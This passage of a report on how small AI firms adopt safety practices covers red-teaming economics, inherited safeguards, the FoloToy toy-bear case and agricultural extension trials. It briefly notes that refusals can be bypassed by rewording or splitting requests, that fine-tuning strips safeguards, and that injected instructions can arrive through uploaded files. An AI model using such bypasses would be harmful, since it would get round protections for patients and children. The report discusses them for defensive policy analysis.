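After five years, 5% of firms in the starting case have an up-to-date practice, compared with 20% in the case with more outside influence and 10% in the case with more imitation. Adoption eventually levels off at 17% in the starting case, 33% with more outside influence and 52% with more imitation. More imitation still leads to higher adoption than more outside influence, but only after more than nine years, which is a very long time in AI. Adoption would be higher in all three cases if firms fell behind less often, and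 someone could help with that by updating the tests for them.

Imitation is also more local than in the Bass model, which treats every firm as equally likely to copy every other. In a study of 24 Korean villages, Rogers and Lawrence Kincaid found that 57% of couples used family planning in one village and 26% in another, although the national programme had promoted contraception equally in both. Neighbours and village leaders encouraged it in the first village but not in the second. Similarly, suppliers of clinic software may watch each other closely but pay no attention to toy makers.

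People also believe some messengers more than others. Rogers concludes that mass media are good at making people aware of an innovation, but that peers are better at persuading them to adopt it. Most people, he writes, rely less on scientific studies than on the opinion of someone like themselves who has tried it. Researchers have since tested peer influence in trials with farmers.

### When red teaming pays for the firm

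The model treats p and q as fixed numbers, but behind them are people who decide whether the work is worth doing. A simple inequality describes that decision. A firm that cares only about its own expected costs and gains will adopt a safety practice if

s·d·H + m ≥ c.

- H is the total harm, in money, that an incident would do to everyone.
- d is the fall in the probability of an incident when the firm adopts the practice.
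- s is the share of the harm that the firm itself bears, for example through compensation and lost contracts.
- m is the market gain, meaning the extra profit from customers who prefer a supplier that follows the practice.
- c is what the practice costs the firm.

Suppose the appointment firm is considering a $25,000 round of red teaming. If the assistant overlooked an emergency, it would do $2 million of harm, mostly to patients and their families. As in the earlier example, red teaming would lower the chance of such an incident from 3% to 1%, so d is 0.02. The firm would bear a fifth of the harm, so s is 0.2. No customer has asked about testing, so m is zero.

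The firm's expected gain is 0.2 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $8,000. That is less than the $25,000 cost, so the firm declines, even if its staff are careful and well informed. For society as a whole, including the firm, the expected reduction in harm is 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000, which is more than the cost. Declining saves the firm $17,000 but leaves society $15,000 worse off.

Each way of encouraging the practice changes a different term in the inequality. The last column shows how much each term alone would have to change before the firm accepted.

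| Source of change | Main effect | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Raises d, because the firm tests for the right things | 0.0625 |
| Testing tools | Lower c | $8,000 |
| Liability | Raises s | 0.625 |
| Customers | Raise m | $17,000 |

Better-aimed tests alone cannot persuade this firm to do red teaming. The chance of an incident was already only 3%, so d cannot rise above 0.03, and even perfect red teaming would save the firm just $12,000. An adviser who knows where to look may still help by cutting the cost of red teaming. The adviser may also correct a founder who has underestimated the risk or the harm, which matters because the firm acts on its own estimates. In a survey of 256 computer users, Wynn and colleagues found that people's beliefs about threats, the proposed precautions and their own abilities influenced whether they intended to take those precautions.

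Liability is limited by what a firm can pay. If a firm is worth $400,000 in total, a court can make it pay for at most a fifth of a $2 million harm, however strict the law is. The market gain from a practice can change suddenly, even when the practice stays the same. Galasso argues in *The rise of risk-mitigating technologies* that the COVID-19 pandemic made consumers care more about safety, and that companies should respond to such shifts when they design products. PIRG's report on the Kumma teddy bear may have made consumers care more about the safety of AI toys.

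Small changes in several terms can together lead a firm to adopt a practice when no single change would. If a free tool cut the cost to $12,500 and one clinic's preference for a tested product was worth $5,000, the firm would gain $13,000 overall and go ahead. A firm far from adopting the practice may ignore a good tool completely, which makes the tool look useless even though it was only insufficient on its own.

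The inequality leaves out some motives. Many founders would feel terrible about an injured patient even if the injury cost them nothing, and a small firm may weigh a rare disaster more heavily than its average cost. The inequality also gives a reason not to spread every practice to every firm. If an incident at another firm would do only $1 million of harm, the same red teaming would cost $25,000 and prevent $20,000 of expected harm, so that firm would be right to refuse it even after counting all the harm to society.

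### What a firm can learn from outside

Two firms with the same costs and customers can get different results from the same advice. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, take it in and use it. This ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know about the subject. A company's own research therefore produces results and also helps its staff understand other people's.

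Suppose a hosting platform warns its customers about a new kind of prompt injection. At one firm, a programmer who has red teamed the product before sees that the attack could arrive through the leaflets that clinics upload, and tests for it that afternoon. At another firm, nobody has done such work, and nobody acts on the warning. In the inequality, the second firm has a lower d for the same practice because its tests would be worse, and a higher c because they would take longer.

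Cohen and Levinthal also argued that absorptive capacity builds on itself. A firm that invests early finds later developments easier to follow, while one that neglects a fast-moving field may eventually stop recognising what it is missing. This is a reason to start small, such as by having one employee spend an afternoon on red teaming, even if it finds few problems.

It also means that free information may help capable firms most. Murcott lists an "innovativeness/need paradox", in which the people who would gain most from an innovation are usually the last to adopt it. The hospitals that used ready-made models and tested them least fit this pattern. Anyone trying to reach the firms with the least knowledge will probably have to supply some of the skill as well as information.

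### Pressures to conform and adoption in name only

Firms also adopt practices because other organisations expect them to. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, 1983) attributes the growing similarity of organisations in the same field to three kinds of pressure.

Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organisations that a firm depends on. A hospital that will not buy untested software puts coercive pressure on its suppliers, even if no law requires the tests. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others that seem successful, especially when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn similar methods in training and take them from job to job. A programmer who moves from a frontier lab to the appointment firm might consider it normal to red team a product before launch and be surprised that nobody there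 does.

In the Bass model, a new law would raise p, which measures outside influence, while q measures copying between firms. A profession can raise both, by training newcomers and by giving its members peers to compare themselves with. Many small AI developers depend on a single lab or platform, which could easily force them to adopt a practice. Professional pressure on them is weaker, because AI testing has nothing like the long shared training of nurses or accountants.

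DiMaggio and Powell also warn that organisations can become more alike without becoming better at their work, because conforming gains them acceptance. A firm under pressure to red team may download a list of rude prompts, run it once against the model without the clinic's leaflets or calendar, and write "red teamed" on its website. A survey would count that firm as an adopter, but its fidelity, the degree to which it carries out the practice as intended, would be close to zero.

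Researchers too can miss how people adapt an innovation. In 1954 an Iowa farmer told Rogers at length about the unusual ways he used a weedkiller, but Rogers recorded him only as an adopter. In the 1970s researchers began to study such changes, which they called re-invention, and found many of them. Rogers concludes that an innovation spreads faster and stays in use longer when people can adapt it to their own situation.

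So a promoter could sensibly fix the parts of a practice that make it effective and leave the rest open, since insisting on perfect fidelity may slow its spread and allowing any change may spread only its name. For red teaming, somebody should seriously try to break the complete product before launch, a person with the power to delay the launch should read the results, and the firm should repeat the successful attacks after making repairs. The firm can choose how many attacks to write, which tool to use and whether the attacker is a programmer. Deng and colleagues make a related recommendation in their review. They want researchers to design such practices as part of a team's daily workflow instead of as isolated tools or compliance documents, and they want regulators to value real accountability over correct procedure.

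The inequality shows why pressure from customers can produce the empty version. Suppose a clinic will sign a contract worth $20,000 in profit with any supplier that says it red teams. Real red teaming costs the appointment firm $25,000 and brings it $8,000 in avoided losses and $20,000 from the contract, a net gain of $3,000. Running the rude prompts costs $1,000, prevents no losses and wins the same contract, a net gain of $19,000. If the clinic instead asks to see which attacks succeeded and what the firm changed afterwards, the rude prompts no longer win the contract, and real red teaming is more profitable.

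## Safeguards passed down through models, platforms and testing tools

The appointment firm turned down a $25,000 round of red teaming because it expected to gain $8,000 from it. Suppose its hosting platform offers a content filter for $100 a year. Even if the filter lowers the chance of a serious incident by only a tenth of a percentage point, it saves the firm an expected $400 (0.2 × 0.001 × $2 million), so even a weak safeguard is worth buying at that price. If the platform turns the filter on for every customer, the firm does not have to decide whether to use it.

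Labs, platforms and makers of free software pass down several safeguards in this way. The best evidence of how far a default can spread a protective practice comes from website encryption, an older problem.

### How encryption became normal for small websites

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website so that other people on the network cannot read or alter a page on its way to the reader. To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a digitally signed file that links an encryption key to the site's domain name.

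*Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and they had to do it again every year or so. About a fifth of certificates lapsed because nobody renewed them in time.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server requests, installs and renews them automatically. By January 2019 it had issued certificates for 223 million domain names. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs it, had spent about $3 million in the previous year.

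The share of page loads encrypted with HTTPS at least doubled over the same period. According to ISRG (2019), it rose from 39% to more than 80% in four years. ISRG (2025) puts the starting point below 30% and the share at around 80% ever since the rise.

Most of the new users were small. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2017) studied the first year of Let's Encrypt certificates and found that 98% of the domains were outside the million most popular. Three companies that host websites for others accounted for 47% of the domains: Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, with 22%, OVH with 19% and Shopify with 6%. These companies obtained certificates on their customers' behalf, so three decisions covered about two million domains, and many of the sites' owners had probably never heard of Let's Encrypt. In January 2016, soon after the launch, Automattic alone accounted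 for almost 64% of the domains.

Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for the rise in encryption. Aertsen and colleagues describe a rush to encrypt after the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and researchers could not run a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of free certificates. Still, the jumps in adoption at individual hosting companies are hard to explain without the defaults.

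Automatic renewal also helped adopters keep up the practice after they had started it. This matters for AI, where adopters can fall behind as their products change. Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage administrators to automate renewal. Aertsen and colleagues found that owners or their software correctly renewed most certificates after the first 90 days.

However, getting a certificate did not guarantee that a site used it. When Aertsen and colleagues connected to domains that had been issued certificates, they found one correctly installed on 63%, which they consider a minimum. Encryption also protects only the connection. A criminal can get a certificate for a fake bank site, and Aas and colleagues list such phishing sites among the problems Let's Encrypt has not solved.

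AI safeguards are harder to pass down than website security certificates. The same kind of certificate works for a bakery and a bank, and visitors' browsers check it automatically. But a filter that suits a bank's chatbot may be wrong for a clinic's, and patients' browsers won't warn them if it is.

### Refusals trained into the model

The first safeguard a firm receives is the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a newly trained model has broad abilities but no such tendency, so the lab trains it further on examples of good responses, including refusals. The lab may then have people compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer, or have another AI system judge the answers against written principles.

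The lab maintains this safeguard and includes it in the price of the model. The firm has the safeguard from its first message. For requests that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, the lab is also far better placed than the firm to decide what the model should refuse.

However, this training changes the model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability. The Forum says a model trained to refuse a direct request may still comply if someone rewords the request, splits it into steps or puts it in a different context. Labs can fix these weaknesses as people discover them, but users find new ones.

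A refusal may also be the wrong response for a particular product. If a patient asks the appointment assistant how many painkillers are safe to take at once, a general-purpose model might reasonably give the dose on the packet or decline to answer. The clinic instead wants the assistant to ask whether the patient has already taken too many, and to alert a nurse to the message. The lab cannot train that response into a model it sells to everyone, so the firm has to build it.

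### Filters from the host and from open-weight developers

A content filter usually contains a classifier, a model that estimates whether a message belongs to a category such as hate, sexual content or self-harm.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a November 2024 meeting at which Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to discuss safety tools for open models. According to the paper, most closed models that companies offer through an API come with some built-in protection, such as input and output filters, but a firm that runs an open-weight model has to assemble its own protection from tools that often duplicate each other and do not work together.

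A small firm can download an open-weight classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, for free. The classifier's developer may publish new versions, but the firm must install them, provide the computing power and decide what happens to a blocked message. The firm can also use a filter hosted by another company. François and colleagues mention one from the French developer Mistral that also works with open models. A hosted filter leaves the firm with less maintenance, but the firm has to send its users' messages to another company, which a clinic may not allow.

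A filter can miss harmful messages and block harmless ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and blocks 1% of harmless ones. The appointment assistant receives 10,000 messages a month, 20 of them harmful. The filter catches 18 and misses two. It also blocks about 100 harmless messages, so roughly 85% of the messages it blocks are harmless.

These rates are invented, and real rates depend on who is writing. Patients write to clinics about bleeding, overdoses and sexual health, often in words that a filter for self-harm or sexual content is meant to catch. A filter that makes few errors on ordinary conversation could therefore block messages from many patients who need help. The firm needs to measure both rates on messages like those its patients send.

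The firm may then want to adjust the filter. Most classifiers produce a probability score, and whoever runs the filter chooses the score above which it blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. François and colleagues note that some hosted services do not give developers these scores, so developers cannot calculate the usual measures of this trade-off. With an open-weight classifier, the firm can see the scores and set the threshold itself.

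No threshold helps with a harm that the filter was not built to recognise. François and colleagues cite research on software for transcribing medical consultations that had put invented treatments into patients' records. A filter for violence or hate would not block the name of a treatment that no doctor had mentioned. The appointment assistant could likewise politely tell a patient to come on the wrong day, and the filter would not catch the error.

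Local sensitivities cause similar gaps. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) describes how two companies, Fourtitude.asia and Dynamo AI, tested a customer-service chatbot as part of a Singapore testing programme. They checked for common problems such as invented answers and leaked data, and also tested how the chatbot handled religion, race, politics and royalty. They concluded that developers must fit safeguards to each product's context rather than copy them from another product. The account is short and comes from two companies, one of which sells AI safety services, but it agrees with PIRG's findings on toys.

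*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the PIRG report that described the Kumma teddy bear (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), found that some toy makers had added their own protections, but that these varied in quality and sometimes failed completely. A general filter would be unreliable because the same instructions for lighting a match can be useful to an adult with a camping stove and dangerous to a four-year-old. The filter therefore needs information about who is asking.

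### Free testing software and public benchmarks

Free software can also help a firm test its product. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. The user supplies test messages, chooses how to score the answers and connects the model or product. Inspect then runs the tests and records the results. Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, combines ready-made tests with tools for red teaming. Both are open source, so a firm pays only for the model's answers and its own staff's time.

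Staff time is likely to be the larger cost. GovTech Singapore's basic set for its chatbots had 1,600 test messages. A programmer at the appointment firm would need more than 13 hours to read that many answers at half a minute each. The firm could have another language model score them instead, but then somebody would have to check a sample of its scores.

A public benchmark supplies both the test messages and the scoring. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains AILuminate, which grades chat models on their responses to messages in twelve categories of hazard, including self-harm, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. A small firm can compare the published grades for free before it chooses a model. But a model's grade does not cover material the firm adds later, such as leaflets, a calendar or instructions.

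Even people who build safety benchmarks have doubts about them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The four who worked in industry at the time said they did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations and relied instead on red teaming, records of real use and user feedback. One developer had published a benchmark on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any startup had adopted it.

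Five people recruited through professional networks and social media cannot represent the field, but Li and colleagues also cite a wider review of 210 safety benchmarks, in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about how to label their own test items. People sometimes disagree about safety itself. One interviewee, who had worked on a mental health benchmark, said even clinical psychiatrists found it hard to agree on what counted as harm.

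Benchmarks also become outdated. Li and colleagues describe how public test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without being safer. The meaning of harmful language also changes. There is no agreed way to announce that a benchmark is no longer useful, and a firm that downloads a benchmark may not know whether anyone still maintains it.

Benchmarks are most useful to a small firm for ruling out poor models. If two models cost the same and one scores much worse on a self-harm benchmark, the firm has a good reason to avoid the weaker one.

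### Fine-tuning and the hobbyist problem

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals, even by accident, and the problem persists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge may also be reversible with modest effort. In *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues write that people can unlock harmful abilities in open-weight models that seem safe at release. Some researchers are trying to build models that stop working well when retrained for a harmful purpose. Kale and colleagues say that methods that block such retraining but allow ordinary fine-tuning remain largely unexplored for child sexual abuse material.

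A firm that fine-tunes a model has to test again whether it refuses harmful requests, because the original model's benchmark grade is no longer good evidence that it will. If the firm only wants the assistant to sound friendlier, changing the instructions may be safer than fine-tuning.

Careful firms can run those tests, but Kale and colleagues are also concerned about people who have little reason to. They list the "hobbyist ecosystem", meaning individuals who build on published models for interest or fun, as one of 15 open problems. Hobbyists may lack the resources, incentives or supervision to keep the original model's safeguards, and most safety efforts are aimed at companies. Kale and colleagues suggest education, but say that researchers have hardly studied whether it works with this group. Such research is difficult because researchers who approach these communities risk harassment.

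The scale of the abuse makes the gap serious. According to Kale and colleagues, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. Better detection and reporting may account for some of the increase. Kale and colleagues say that most of the abusive material comes from open-source models. Education could help only with hobbyists who dropped a safeguard carelessly, not with people who removed it on purpose, and Kale and colleagues do not say how much of the material comes from each group.

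The case for passing safeguards down is also unusually strong in this area. In the United States it is illegal to generate such images even for a test, so a small maker of image software cannot directly test whether its product will produce them. Developers test related but legal subjects or skip the tests. The small firm therefore depends heavily on what the model's developer removed from the training data and on the host's filters.

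A customer may be unable to find out what safeguards a model has. Kale and colleagues read the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had no model or system card. Of the nine that did, only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 discussed child safety and abuse material. The other developers may have safeguards that their public documentation does not describe.

Kale and colleagues want new technical methods, whereas Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judged the methods for preventing such images comparatively mature and saw adoption as the main difficulty. The two views may apply to different parts of the supply chain. A company that runs its own image generator can already screen training data, check prompts and block outputs. Once somebody downloads the model, the prompt and output checks work only if that person keeps them.

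Platforms that distribute models could make safeguards the default, much as website hosts did with encryption, since hobbyists usually get their models from these platforms. Kale and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face generally prohibit models that can produce abuse material, but enforce the rule unevenly. Platforms usually wait for somebody to report a model before removing it. Some also block re-uploads of known harmful models, but a slightly altered copy can get past a check for exact matches. Kale and colleagues recommend that platforms agree on common rules and evaluate models before offering them.

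### OpenAI's rules and the FoloToy bear

A firm that buys access to a lab's model accepts the lab's usage policy when it signs up, and the lab can cut the firm off for breaking it. The lab pays for enforcement, but the firm still has to read the policy and keep its product within it.

Before publishing their findings about the Kumma bear, Murray and colleagues asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI referred them to its policy, which required those companies to "keep minors safe", and said it also offered developers tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers had to use these tools, or whether they did. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default, although OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot.

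OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the bear's maker, within days of the report. FoloToy paused sales, but the bear was back on sale before the end of November. Futurism found that the models owners could choose for it included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported in December that when PIRG tested the bear again, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks.

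The suspension's effect is still unclear. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still advertising access to GPT-5.1 in March 2026, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy remained cut off. FoloToy may have advertised access it did not have, or it may have opened another account. It could also keep selling the bear with another supplier's model. Changing suppliers also changes the model's refusals and filters, so a firm's earlier safety tests no longer apply.

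OpenAI's response shows that a provider can act quickly once it knows about a violation. It is much weaker evidence that a provider can find one before a child is exposed. OpenAI had a rule, detection tools and monitoring, but the suspension came after adults at a consumer group bought a $99 toy bear and talked to it. OpenAI's public statements don't indicate that its monitoring had detected the bear earlier.

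A single case cannot show how often monitoring fails. If OpenAI had stopped another toy maker before launch, the public would probably never have heard of it. To judge the monitoring, outsiders would need to know how many violations OpenAI found itself, how many it learned of from others, and how long each product had been on sale when OpenAI found out.

In a later, more systematic test of the sign-up process, PIRG researchers applied for developer access to models from five companies. According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the intended product and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Google prohibits the use of its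 models in products for minors, but PIRG found online claims that at least five AI toys used them.

Asking that question at sign-up would take very little effort. A dishonest firm could lie, but the provider would learn from an honest one that the person asking about matches is probably a child, information that a filter for single messages lacks. The provider could then apply stricter filters to that account, or ask for test results before allowing it to serve the public. RJ Cross, one of PIRG's authors, told Landymore that she would at least want a list of everyone who said they were making a product for children.

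Stricter checks would also burden small developers. A two-person startup might wait weeks for approval that a large toy company could get through its account manager, and might instead choose an open-weight model, which it could use without approval. Providers could limit this problem by reserving the longer review for products aimed at children, patients and other people at unusual risk.

### What the appointment firm inherits

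The twelve-person firm is well placed to inherit safeguards because it rents its model through a hosting platform and does not fine-tune it. It can get every safeguard in the table for little money.

| Safeguard | Who maintains it | Cost to the firm | What it does for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | The lab | Included in the model's price | Declines many plainly dangerous requests |
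| Hosted filter | The hosting platform | Included, or a charge for use | Blocks some abusive or harmful messages |
| Open-weight classifier | Its developer publishes it; the firm runs it | Computing power and staff time | Lets the firm set its own threshold |
| Testing software | A public institute or foundation | Staff time and model use | Repeats the firm's tests after each change |
| Public benchmark | A consortium or research group | Nothing to read published grades | Helps the firm avoid a poor model |
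| Usage rules | The lab and the platform | Time to read and follow them | Tell the firm which uses could lose it access |

The firm probably does not need the open-weight classifier at first. It should start with the host's filter and read what the filter blocks during testing. If the filter stops patients from describing their symptoms, the firm can change the filter's settings or send blocked messages to clinic staff instead of returning an error.

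The firm still has to do most of the six tasks on its list. No supplier can decide which failures matter most at a clinic, write realistic test messages or name the staff who read messages about symptoms. Refusals and filters also cannot replace limits on the assistant's permissions, because a request to cancel an appointment looks harmless even when it comes from someone other than the patient.

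The host also cannot tell that a patient arrived on Tuesday for an appointment the assistant had booked for Thursday, so the firm and the clinic must count such mistakes. Because it relies on suppliers, the firm should also prepare for being suspended by one or having its model retired. When either happens, the assistant will stop working or need a full set of new tests.

To do all this, the firm needs someone who knows how to test an AI product, and perhaps none of its twelve employees has done it before.

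## Agricultural extension: advisers, demonstrations and peer farmers

Small farms, like the appointment firm, rarely employ anyone to look for better methods. For more than a century, governments have sent them advisers through extension services, publicly funded bodies that help small producers adopt practices that researchers have developed. Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, counted nearly a million extension staff worldwide, more than 90% of them in developing countries.

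Economists have tested extension in dozens of randomised trials, some of which compare different messengers giving the same advice. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI safety practices.

### How the American service works

In 1903 Seaman Knapp, an agent of the US Department of Agriculture, wanted farmers near Terrell, Texas, to try better ways of growing their crops. A local farmer, Walter Porter, tried the methods on his own land, and people in the town raised a fund to cover any loss. Porter made a profit. A government farm might not have convinced other farmers, because they could assume that only a government could afford its methods.

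Congress extended this approach nationwide with the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. The act gave each state $10,000 a year for its agricultural college to offer "instruction and practical demonstrations" to people who were not students there. States could get more, depending on their rural population, if they matched the extra money. The colleges already had experiment stations, where researchers tested crops and methods, and the new service employed agents who lived and worked in the counties.

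Suppose a research station breeds a wheat that resists a common disease. A county agent persuades a farmer to plant a strip of it beside the usual variety, and invites the neighbours to compare the two at harvest. If the new wheat does badly on heavy clay, the agent tells the researchers, who can test it on clay before the agent recommends it to anyone else.

Many countries copied the American use of extension advisers but not the advisers' means of reporting problems back to researchers. Anderson and Feder point out that the American service is part of the university system, while in most developing countries separate organisations do the research. Researchers in those organisations win recognition from other scientists, so they have little reason to work on the problems that advisers bring them.

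Anderson and Feder also explain which advice needs public money. A company that sells seed has a reason to explain how to use it, and a farmer may pay for a plan for a particular field. General knowledge about growing crops is harder to charge for, because farmers who did not pay can learn it from those who did. Similarly, a company that sells content filters will gladly explain them, but nobody earns much by telling the appointment firm to give its assistant fewer permissions.

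### The rise and fall of Training and Visit

From 1975 to 1998 the World Bank promoted Training and Visit, a highly organised form of extension, in more than 50 developing countries. Specialists regularly trained the advisers. According to AIR's *Cultivating Success*, each adviser then visited a fixed list of "contact farmers" every other week, and these farmers were expected to teach their neighbours.

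Kenya's program of field visits by agricultural advisers began in two districts in 1982 and soon covered about 90% of the country's arable land. Advisers were supposed to visit 10% to 15% of farmers in their fields every two weeks, or 20% to 30% every month. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999) reports that when the Bank's evaluators returned to households that researchers had surveyed in 1982 and 1990, they found that only 2% of all farmers, and 7% of contact farmers, regularly met an adviser in the fields at least once a month.

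In 1996 the Bank suspended its payments, and a lack of funds disrupted field work for almost the whole year. The evaluators later found that 60% of contact farmers and 88% of other farmers had noticed no change in the service.

The advice also didn't match what farmers wanted. They wanted demonstrations and help with complex practices, but mostly got simple messages about growing maize. Poorer farmers wanted advice on cheaper methods and on crops that their richer neighbours did not grow. Frequent personal visits are worth their high cost when an adviser has to fit complicated advice to one farm, but a radio broadcast could have delivered these simple messages.

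Advisers had little reason to do better. Anderson and Feder argue that only farmers can easily tell whether an adviser is any good, but that public services rarely give them a say. Managers cannot separate the effect of advice from that of rain or prices, so they count staff, spending and reports. Some advisers spent their time on work that paid extra, such as promoting supplies for a commission.

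Farmers' opinions of the advice were also a poor guide to its effect. Farmers in Kenya who had received advice rated it useful, but most of them, including most contact farmers, had not applied it. They said they would pay for extension, though much less than it cost the government, and they wanted fewer visits. A programme for AI firms could be misled in the same way if it judged its advisers by client satisfaction.

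*The rise and fall of training and visit extension* (Anderson, Feder and Ganguly, 2006) attributes the system's end mainly to running costs that governments could not afford from their own budgets. Poor evaluation probably helped it last as long as it did. An early study by Bindlish and Evenson had found very high returns in Kenya. *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya* re-examined that study and called for more care with the data behind World Bank policy. The 1999 evaluators could not establish any significant effect on farm productivity, although they thought the system might have brought some benefit in its early years.

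### Who persuades a farmer

Training and Visit relied on contact farmers to persuade other farmers, and advisers tended to pick better-off farmers for the role. Anderson and Feder suggest that this made others less inclined to copy them. The economists Ariel BenYishay and Mushfiq Mobarak tested the idea in 168 villages in Malawi. More than half of the Malawian government's adviser posts were vacant in 2009, and the average adviser in the study was responsible for 2,450 households.

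The trial in *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) promoted two techniques, each in the four districts where it suited the climate. In pit planting, farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water, instead of along ridges. In Chinese composting, they make fertiliser from what is left of the crop after harvest. At the start, only 12% of farmers in the comparison villages had heard of pit planting, and 1% had ever done it.

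The researchers randomly assigned each village to one of four groups. *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that in 25 villages a government adviser alone promoted the technique. In 50, the adviser trained a "lead farmer", whom the adviser had chosen as a literate early adopter with standing in the village. In 45, the adviser trained five "peer farmers", whom the village's social groups had nominated as ordinary farmers. The other 48 villages received no information about either technique.

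Half of the messengers in each group could also earn a reward. They earned it in the first year if farmers' average score on a knowledge test rose by 20 percentage points, and again in the second year if adoption rose by 20 points. The reward was a bicycle for advisers, a large bag of fertiliser for lead farmers, and a package of legume seeds for each peer farmer. Rewards totalled about $80 per village, whether they went to one lead farmer or were split among five peer farmers.

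The table shows how many percentage points higher adoption was after two years than in the comparison villages. The two sources give different figures.

| Messenger | Pit planting, no reward (2014 paper) | Pit planting, reward (2014 paper) | Pit planting, reward (J-PAL) | Composting, reward (2014 paper) | Composting, reward (J-PAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government adviser | 2.2 | 5.5 | 0 | 19.0 | 12.6 |
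| One lead farmer | About 0 | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | 1.7 | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

Without rewards, neither lead farmers nor peer farmers had a detectable effect on pit planting, and in the 2014 paper no messenger had one on composting. With rewards, peer farmers did best on both techniques in both sources. Lead farmers and advisers rank differently in the two sources, so the trial does not settle whether a lead farmer is more effective than an adviser. Each figure also comes from few villages, only about six treated villages for some and about a dozen for the others, because each group was split by reward and by technique.

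The rewards seem to have worked by getting the peer farmers to make an effort. Rewarded peer farmers scored as well as the lead farmers on the knowledge test, while unrewarded ones scored little better than similar untrained people in other villages. J-PAL reports that 81.2% of rewarded peer farmers held at least one demonstration or training session, compared with 39.1% of unrewarded ones. Neighbours also rated the rewarded peer farmers as more honest and more knowledgeable, even though a reward could have made them look like salespeople.

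Knowledge alone did not lead to adoption. Farmers in villages with an unrewarded adviser scored 18 to 20 points higher on the first-year test than farmers in the comparison villages. This was the largest gain of any group, but few of these farmers took up either technique.

Villagers talked to the lead farmer more often than to the average peer farmer, were more likely to be related to him, and trusted him more. But 42.7% said the average peer farmer's land was about the size of their own, compared with 33.9% for lead farmers. The peer farmers whose land and use of supplies were most like their neighbours' were the most persuasive. BenYishay and Mobarak conclude that farmers listen to people who work under similar conditions, because those people's results are a better guide to what will happen on the listener's own land.

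Five peer farmers can talk to more neighbours than one lead farmer can, so BenYishay and Mobarak compared large villages that had peer farmers with small villages that had a lead farmer, which made the number of messengers per household about the same. The rewarded peer farmers still came out ahead by 23 points. However, the study did not randomly assign how similar messengers were to their neighbours, and farmers with average-sized plots may differ from richer ones in other ways that matter. The evidence for the effect of the rewards is stronger because the study offered them at random.

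### How many adopters a farmer needs to know

The Bass model sums up imitation in a single number, q, without saying how many adopters a person has to know before copying them. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2018), in *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, start from the decision of one farmer, who at first thinks that a new method is as likely to fail as to pay off. Each informed neighbour's report is correct with probability α, which is more than one half. If n neighbours all report that the method pays, the farmer should believe them with probability

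α^n / (α^n + (1 − α)^n).

Suppose the method costs $100 and brings in $130 if it works and nothing if it fails. The farmer breaks even on average if the chance of success is 100/130, or 77%. One favorable report is enough if reports are 80% accurate. If they are 70% accurate, one favorable report puts the chance of success at only 70%, but two raise it to 84%.

Asking around takes time, so a farmer who knows only one informed person may not bother. Researchers call the spread of a practice "simple contagion" if one informed contact is enough and "complex contagion" if people need several. An adviser who can train two farmers in a village should choose two with separate circles of friends if contagion is simple, and two who share friends if it is complex.

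Beaman and colleagues tested this in 200 other villages in Malawi, again with pit planting. They asked households whom they consulted about farming, mapped each village's network, and calculated which two farmers would spread the method furthest under each theory. In some villages advisers trained the pair for simple contagion, and in others the pair for complex contagion. In a third group the researchers guessed who knew whom from the distance between plots, and in the rest the advisers chose two farmers as they normally would.

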